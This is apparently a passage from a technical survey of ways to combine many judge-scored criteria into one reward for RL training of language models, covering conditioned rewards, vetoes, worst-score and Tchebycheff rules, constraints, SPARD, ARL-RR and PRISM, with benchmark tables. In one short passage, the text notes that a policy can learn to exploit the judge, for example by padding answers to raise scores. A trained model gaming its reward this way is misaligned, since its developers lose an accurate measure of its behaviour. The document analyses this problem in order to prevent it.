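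Two papers questioned whether these optimisers justify their added complexity. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of them with the unweighted sum on image tasks and on simulated robot tasks with reinforcement learning. With standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, the unweighted sum performed as well as the optimisers or better. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of these optimisers work partly by regularising the network, which simpler techniques can also do.

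Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion for translation and image tasks. They found that the special optimisers gave no better trade-offs than a weighted sum with well-chosen fixed weights, and that poorly tuned baselines could make a new optimiser look better than it was. Their result supports weighted sums more than equal weights, because they tried many weightings.

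Later work found limits to this defence. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that when a linear network is too small to fit every task, a weighted sum can't reach every point on its Pareto front, and that the points it misses tend to be the balanced ones. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) kept the weighted sum in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, but proposed an efficient way to search for its weights when there are many tasks.

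This debate is most relevant to methods that correct conflicting gradients, such as the one by Chen and colleagues described in the section on weighted sums. Anyone applying such a method to a judge's scores should first compare it with a well-tuned sum. The debate is less relevant to whether fifteen criteria deserve equal weights, because reward soups differ from multi-task learning. In multi-task learning, a large enough network can often do well on every task at once, and each loss compares the network's output with a known answer. In a reward soup, one response has to satisfy all the criteria, and the scores come from a judge that the policy can learn to exploit. If padding raises four of the scores, an optimiser that follows the combined reward more accurately will just learn to pad sooner.

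## What to change when an equal-weight average fails

The right remedy depends on why the average fails. Sometimes the problem is in the list of criteria or the judge's prompt, and no formula can fix that. If one criterion dominates only because its scores have a wider range, normalising each criterion may be enough. The remedies below are for the remaining cases, and each requires something a plain average doesn't, such as setting a threshold or training an extra policy.

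### An easy criterion crowds out a hard one

In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, on competition math for 500 steps. A response earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length point is much easier to earn. In a run with a smaller model, the model learned to stay within the limit almost every time in about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped.

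Lowering the weight on length did little. Under GDPO, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of overlong answers on the AIME problems from 0.2% to 0.8%. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 53.8%, still below the model's 55.4% before training.

Liu and colleagues then paid the length point only for correct answers. More generally, an easy criterion k counts only if a harder criterion l reaches a threshold t:

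r_k counts if r_l ≥ t, and is 0 otherwise

The table gives the AIME results under GDPO with both versions of the length reward. The untrained model exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers.

| Weight on length | Accuracy, plain reward | Overlong, plain reward | Accuracy, conditioned reward | Overlong, conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
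| 0.50 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

At equal weights, giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy by 4.6 points, while no change of weight on the plain reward gained more than 1.6. A likely reason is that on the hardest problems, all sixteen responses in a rollout group are wrong, so they differ only in length and the update favors the shorter ones. Lowering the length weight has no effect on such a group under GRPO, because rewards of 0 and 0.5 give the same advantages as 0 and 1. Under GDPO, a lower weight makes the update smaller, but it still favors shorter answers because no other reward differs within the group. With the conditioned reward, all sixteen responses get zero, so the group has no effect on length.

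The condition led to more overlong answers with both algorithms but raised accuracy only with GDPO. Averaged over five math benchmarks at equal weights, GDPO's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4% and its overlong answers from 0.2% to 4.9%. With GRPO, accuracy stayed at 68.3% while overlong answers rose from 0.9% to 10.7%.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that weights work more predictably once the condition is in place. The GRPO results fit this conclusion: lowering the weight in steps from 1 to 0.25 raised the average share of overlong answers from 10.7% to 14.6%, then 17.1%, then 20.2%. The GDPO results fit it less well, because most of the change came with the first small cut in the weight and further cuts had little effect.

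A reward soup could apply the same rule to the four criteria that tend to favor longer answers, such as knowledge recitation, so that they add nothing to the reward unless accuracy is at least 4. The reward for an answer with a 2 for accuracy and 5s on everything else would then fall from 0.95 under the plain average to 0.68, below the 0.75 for an answer with 4s throughout.

However, conditioning makes the judge's mistakes affect the reward more. If the judge mistakenly gives the response with 4s throughout a 3 for accuracy, the plain average falls from 0.75 to 0.73, but the conditioned reward falls to 0.53. The threshold should be where the judge scores reliably, even if that differs from the ideal standard.

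### A low score that nothing should offset

Conditioning only ties one criterion to another, so a stricter rule is necessary when a single failure should disqualify the whole response, as with a fabricated answer or dangerous advice. The most direct one is a veto, also called a floor, which sets the reward to the usual average if the candor score reaches a threshold and to zero otherwise. The worst-score rule uses the lowest score as the reward. Applying a curve with diminishing returns, such as a square root, to each score before averaging makes a rise from 1 to 2 worth more than a rise from 4 to 5.

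The table applies these rules to two responses from earlier sections. The lopsided one has a 1 for candor and 5s elsewhere, and the balanced one has 4s throughout. In the last column, the judge has mistakenly given the balanced response a 2 for candor.

| Reward | Lopsided | Balanced | Balanced, candor misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.933 | 0.750 | 0.717 |
| Veto if candor is below 3 | 0 | 0.750 | 0 |
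| Worst score | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Average of square roots | 0.933 | 0.866 | 0.842 |
| Average of fifth roots | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.932 |

The veto and the worst score both rank the balanced response first, but the judge's mistake sharply lowers that response's score under both. The mistake barely changes the square-root score, but the square root still ranks the lopsided response first. The fifth root ranks the balanced response first by a narrow margin, and one misread score can reverse the order.

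### Setting a veto

A veto's threshold should come from examples. People can mark which of a few hundred responses have an unacceptable fault, then check which of the judge's scores separates those from the rest. The share of acceptable responses the threshold rejects matters as much as the share of bad ones it catches. If each of fifteen vetoes wrongly rejects 2% of good responses, and the mistakes are independent, together they reject 26% of good responses. Giving a veto to two or three criteria is therefore better than giving one to all fifteen. A second judge from another model family can confirm each rejection, which takes little extra compute if rejections are rare.

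With group normalisation, a veto can also greatly reduce what the policy learns from a group about the other criteria. Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. GRPO gives them advantages of +1.05, +0.52, −0.35 and −1.22. If a veto sets the first reward to zero, the advantages become −1.49, +0.61, +0.50 and +0.38. The vetoed response drops from first to last, as intended, but the gap between the second and fourth responses shrinks from 1.75 to 0.23.

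When every response in a group fails, they all get zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. If 90% of the policy's responses to a prompt fail, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. One fix is to rank failing responses by the criterion they fail. For example, the reward could be r_c − 1 whenever the candor score r_c is below the threshold. A 1 from the judge for candor would then give a reward of −1, and a 2 would give −0.75. Both are lower than the reward for any passing response, but the difference between them still trains the policy toward more candor.

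A related approach is to multiply the scores, so that a single zero makes the whole product zero. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes GRPO on the sum of the rewards and on their product among its baselines. One test used GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and required answers to be both correct and in a prescribed format. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, using the product instead of the sum raised the share of answers that met both requirements from 6.25% to 9.60%. It lowered the share from 21.21% to 11.16% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 27.46% to 24.11% for Qwen2.5-3B.

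On tool calling, the product did much better than the sum on format (88.22% correct compared with 64.43%) and about equally well on the benchmark's own measure of accuracy (51.01% and 51.27%). The two were within 0.01 points on helpfulness and safety. Requiring high scores on every reward at once can therefore help or hurt, even with two or three rewards. A product of fifteen judge scores would be riskier, because a single score of 1, given by mistake or because the criterion doesn't apply, would remove the entire reward.

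### Constraints on the policy's average behavior

A veto applies to single responses. Constrained optimisation instead sets a target for the policy as a whole, such as an average candor score of at least t, and maximises the average reward subject to that target. The usual method adds the constrained criterion to the reward with an extra weight λ and adjusts λ during training:

reward = R + λ r_c

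λ ← max(0, λ + η (t − mean r_c))

λ rises when average candor is below the target and falls when it is above. The step size η controls how quickly λ changes. Of the two responses above, the balanced one scores higher once λ exceeds 0.244. Suppose the target is 0.7, average candor stays at 0.4 and η is 0.05. Each update then adds 0.015 to λ, and the ranking changes after 17 updates.

At any moment, the policy therefore trains on an ordinary weighted sum. With λ at 0.244, candor has a quarter of the total weight, the same as the fixed weight found in the section on weighted sums. The trainer doesn't have to guess that weight in advance, and the method lowers it when candor is no longer a problem.

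A target for the average still lets high-scoring responses make up for low-scoring ones. If three quarters of the responses score 1.00 for candor and a quarter score 0, the average is 0.75. Someone who cares about individual failures should limit how often they occur, for example by requiring that no more than 1% of responses score below 3 for candor.

Earlier methods for training language models also used constraints of this general kind. Liu and colleagues mention Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that keeps helpfulness and harmlessness separate and adjusts the balance between them during training. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) proposed Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which uses several judges to detect responses that violate constraints.

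Liang and colleagues consider constrained methods hard to optimise and often unstable. One reason may be the update rule, which keeps raising the weight λ while candor is below the target. By the time candor recovers, λ may be much too high, and the policy overshoots before λ comes down. An unreachable target is worse, because λ then grows without limit and eventually outweighs everything else. Capping λ prevents this but means giving up on the target.

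### Worst-score and Tchebycheff rules

The worst-score rule needs no threshold, which makes it attractive when any of the fifteen criteria might fail. But on a five-point scale the worst score can take only five values, so many groups will contain ties. The rule is also very sensitive to noise. Suppose a response deserves a 4 on all fifteen criteria and the judge has a 5% chance of scoring each one a point too low. If these errors are independent, the response's worst score will be a 3 in 54% of cases.

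A compromise is to mix the two rules. With three quarters of the weight on the average and a quarter on the worst score, the lopsided response gets 0.70 and the balanced one still gets 0.75. The misread score would lower the balanced response to 0.60, compared with 0.25 under the worst score alone. Ties are also less common because the reward can take many more than five values.

Criteria that don't apply are a further problem. If a math proof gets a 1 for creativity, that score becomes its reward, however good the proof is. Tchebycheff scalarisation can avoid this, because it measures each score against the best attainable one, z_i. Applied to a single response, the reward is

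R = −max over i of w_i (z_i − r_i)

If no answer to that prompt can reasonably score above 1 for creativity, z_i is 0 and so is the shortfall. With equal weights and every z_i equal to 1, the rule ranks responses by their worst score. Unequal weights allow larger shortfalls on some criteria than on others. If candor has three times the weight of the other criteria, a 4 for candor is as bad as a 2 for another criterion.

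Someone has to estimate z_i for each kind of prompt, and the highest score seen so far is only a rough guide. If the judge mistakenly scored one response too high, that score would look attainable when it isn't. Applying Tchebycheff scalarisation to a policy's average scores solves a different problem, because a mixture of responses that each do well on only some criteria can satisfy it (see the section on weighted sums).

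### Curves with diminishing returns

The square root turns the five possible scores into 0, 0.50, 0.71, 0.87 and 1. A rise from 1 to 2 is then worth almost four times as much as a rise from 4 to 5. This suits criteria such as candor, where moving from 1 to 2 matters most.

The lopsided response has fourteen perfect scores and one zero, so its reward stays at 14/15 under any curve that runs from 0 to 1. A curve can therefore favor the balanced response only by raising its reward above 14/15. For a power of the score, r^a, this requires an exponent below 0.24. The fifth root qualifies, but it turns a 2 into 0.76, so it mostly rewards avoiding a 1 and adds little for further improvement.

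More criteria make the limit tighter. With five criteria, the lopsided response would get 0.80 and the square root would be enough to rank the balanced one first, but with fifteen it isn't. Curves are therefore a poor substitute for a veto, but a good way to express that a criterion matters less once it is satisfied. They also add almost no overhead, produce no extra ties and still reward every improvement.

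### The right balance changes during training

A policy may improve quickly on fluency and level off before it begins to improve on creative writing. The type of prompt matters too, since a coding question shows differences in correctness better than differences in style. *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights on both criteria and prompt types during training.

The set-up is close to a reward soup. DeepSeek-R1, the judge, scores each response separately on eight criteria such as correctness, instruction following and fluency. The policy trains with GRPO on 5,760 real user prompts, which a language model sorted into code, knowledge questions, text transformation and creative writing. One baseline uses the equal-weight average of the eight scores.

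SPARD tracks a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ of the scores on each criterion. Every four steps, it computes the change in a cautious estimate of performance,

Q = (μ − βσ) now − (μ − βσ) before,

and multiplies the criterion's weight by exp(ηQ). It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. With η at 3, a criterion whose estimate rises by 0.02 on a 0–1 scale gains 6% on one whose estimate stays flat.

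To weight prompts, SPARD measures the spread of scores on each criterion among responses to the same prompt. It gives more weight to types of prompt that produce a wide spread on the criteria that currently count most. For example, if code and creative writing are the only two types, and correctness has a typical spread of 0.20 on code and 0.10 on creative writing, SPARD assigns 73% of correctness's influence to code. The prompt weights multiply the loss, so a type with twice the weight has twice the effect on the update.

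The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks, which cover instruction following, science, code, writing and chat.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.12 | 60.56 |
| One overall score from the judge | 45.59 | 61.74 |
| Equal weights | 48.46 | 62.17 |
| SPARD | 50.03 | 63.69 |

SPARD beat equal weights by about 1.5 points with each model and was ahead on six of the seven benchmarks. Some of the larger gains come from only a few questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, SPARD's three-point lead on the science test is six questions out of 198. Equal weights still beat the untrained model and the single overall score with both models.

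Changing the criteria's weights probably accounts for the smaller part of SPARD's gain. Zhi and colleagues removed each half of the method in turn and reported results on five of the benchmarks. Averaging across those five benchmarks gives the following gains over equal weights.

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the criteria's weights only | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Adapt the prompts' weights only | +1.2 | +1.6 |
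| Both | +2.0 | +1.9 |

A trainer who suspects that the weights are wrong might do better to check the prompts first. The mix of prompts determines which criteria show any difference between responses, and the model learns nothing from a criterion on which all responses score the same, whatever its weight. On five benchmarks, the advantage of the full SPARD method was 0.9 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 1.2 for a 14-billion one and 0.2 for a 32-billion one. The largest model did slightly worse with SPARD than with equal weights on instruction following and code.

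Another drawback is that the weight rule multiplies by exp(ηQ) at each update, so gains add up in the exponent. If every change enters some update, the relative weight of two criteria depends only on how much each has improved since the start. A criterion that improved early and then stopped therefore keeps its advantage until others catch up.

SPARD lowers the weight of a criterion that gets worse. In the earlier example, fourteen criteria rise by 0.09 while candor falls by 0.36. If the spread stays the same, SPARD leaves candor with exp(−1.35), or about 26%, of the weight of each of the others. Focal Reward and STAGE instead give more weight to low scores. SPARD suits a run in which criteria improve at different times, but it could speed up the decline of a criterion that conflicts with the rest.

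SPARD adds four settings, which Zhi and colleagues kept the same in all their main experiments. Varying one setting at a time changed the results only mildly. They acknowledge that the reward is still a weighted sum at every step, so SPARD doesn't limit how much a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another.

### Criteria that interfere: one class at a time

If criteria conflict during training, the reward can alternate between them. Lan and colleagues do this in ARL-RR (alternating reinforcement learning with rubric rewards). They sort the criteria for each medical prompt into the five classes from the section on the policy update, such as accuracy and communication quality. In each stage, usually one pass through the data, the reward is the weighted average of the scores for one class. The next stage uses another class, and the cycle repeats.

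Training used 4,000 HealthBench prompts, and testing used the other 1,000. The baseline averaged all the criteria with HealthBench's own weights instead of equal ones. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over five runs.

| Model | All criteria together | One class at a time | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 | 220 → 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 | 260 → 120 |
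| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 | 290 → 140 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 | 340 → 180 |

Alternating scored higher in every case, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. It also beat the weighted average with Llama and Mistral models and with two other training algorithms. The paper reports standard errors of 0.08 to 0.18 points but also lists 1.67 for the 14-billion-parameter model, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. If 1.67 is right, the gain for that model could easily be due to chance.

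This remedy also made each step about twice as fast, because the judge reads fewer criteria. A shorter list may also help the judge score more accurately, which could explain some of the improvement. Lan and colleagues' explanation is that averaging shrinks the variance of the reward, but this is weak for GRPO, for the reasons given in the section on the policy update.

The order of the classes mattered at least as much as alternating between them. With Qwen3-4B, five random orders averaged 0.712. Lan and colleagues then searched for a better order. Before each stage, they trained a separate copy of the policy on each class with part of the data, then trained the policy on the class whose copy scored best, using all the data. Using 20% of the data for the search gave 0.738, and 30% gave 0.746. They still trained on each class three times in fifteen stages, so only the order had changed.

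Searching with 20% of the data lengthened the run by about a fifth, from 160,000 to 190,000 seconds, provided there is enough hardware to train the five copies at once. Total computation roughly doubles, because training five copies on a fifth of the data each takes as much computation as one full pass. The search also needs its own set of test prompts, because it picks the best of five copies at each of fifteen stages, and making those choices on the final test would inflate the result.

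The judge is another reason for caution, because Qwen3-32B supplied both the training rewards and the test scores in the main comparison. When Lan and colleagues trained with smaller judges, those judges greatly overrated the resulting policies. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the policy trained on all the criteria together scored 0.85 by Qwen3-4B's rating and 0.63 by Qwen3-32B's. The policy trained on one class at a time scored 0.84 and 0.66. Training with the largest judge instead of the smallest raised Qwen3-32B's scores by five or six points, more than alternating between classes did with any judge.

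Nothing protects accuracy during a stage that rewards only communication. In the STAGE experiments, a baseline that trained on each criterion once and then dropped it collapsed. ARL-RR may have avoided this because it returns to each class several times. Someone using a fixed list of fifteen criteria could group them into about five classes and log all fifteen scores throughout, to see how much each class's scores fall while the other classes train. Classes assigned by a language model worked slightly less well than the experts' labels but still beat the weighted average. Within a class, a high score on one criterion can still compensate for a low score on another.

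### Separate policies, combined afterwards

Taking turns still leaves one policy that every class pulls about. Liang and colleagues give each reward its own policy and combine their predictions whenever the model writes. Their method, PRISM, also trains a negative policy, which learns to write responses that fail on at least one reward. The combined policy is

π* ∝ (π₁^α₁ · π₂^α₂ · … · π_N^α_N) / π₋^γ

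where the α's set the importance of each reward, γ sets the strength of the negative policy π₋, and the α's add up to 1 + γ. At each token, this means adding the policies' scores for the possible next tokens, each multiplied by its α, and subtracting γ times the negative policy's scores. Users can change the balance after training by changing the α's. A rewarded soup allows this too, but it averages parameters, whereas PRISM combines predictions and so doesn't depend on the averaged parameters making a good model.

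Training N + 1 full models would take a lot of compute, so the policies share one network. A short sequence of learned numbers, called a prefix, determines which policy the network acts as. Training the positive policies updates both the network and their own prefixes, while training the negative policy updates only its prefix, so that the network doesn't learn the bad behavior.

The title of the paper is *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, but the two come close to the same thing in theory. By the paper's own derivation, if every separate policy is optimal, the combined policy is the best one for the reward

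Σ α_k R_k − γψ

where ψ is large if any one of the rewards is low. This is a weighted sum with a penalty for severe failures. Suppose ψ is one minus the worst score and the fifteen criteria have equal α's. The balanced response then overtakes the lopsided one only when γ exceeds 0.32. In an experiment on adjusting the balance, Liang and colleagues set γ to 0.05, which would leave the lopsided response well ahead. PRISM's benefit must therefore come mainly from how training proceeds, as the rewards no longer compete within a single update to one policy.

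The table shows the share of GPQA answers that were both correct and in the prescribed format.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO on the sum | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.00% | 6.25% | 8.71% | 28.35% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.49% | 21.21% | 21.43% | 25.67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.52% | 27.46% | 26.79% | 28.57% |

The large gain in the first row came mostly from format. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from 16.96% with GRPO to 81.25% with PRISM, while the share of correct answers, whatever their format, rose only from 29.46% to 33.04%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports that PRISM beat the best alternative by 8.0 points overall. The overall score includes a GPQA average of 58.45, but the average of the three GPQA figures is actually 47.62, and correcting it reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

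PRISM's gains were smaller on other tasks. On tool calling, accuracy on the benchmark's own measure was 53.46% with PRISM, 52.13% with GDPO and 51.27% with GRPO on the sum. Removing the negative policy lowered PRISM's accuracy to 52.84%, and replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered it to 52.56%. On three tests of helpfulness and safety, PRISM's average was 0.04 to 0.15 points above the best alternative.

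In an experiment with three rewards, PRISM came close to its best results after about 3,000 steps, while the other methods needed more than 6,000. But each PRISM step runs four policies, so generating responses for 3,000 steps takes about as much computation as for 12,000 steps with a single policy. After training, the combined model still has to run every policy for each token it writes. Fifteen criteria would need sixteen policies, and these experiments used at most three rewards. Grouping the criteria into three or four classes first would reduce the computation, but each class would still use a plain average of its criteria.
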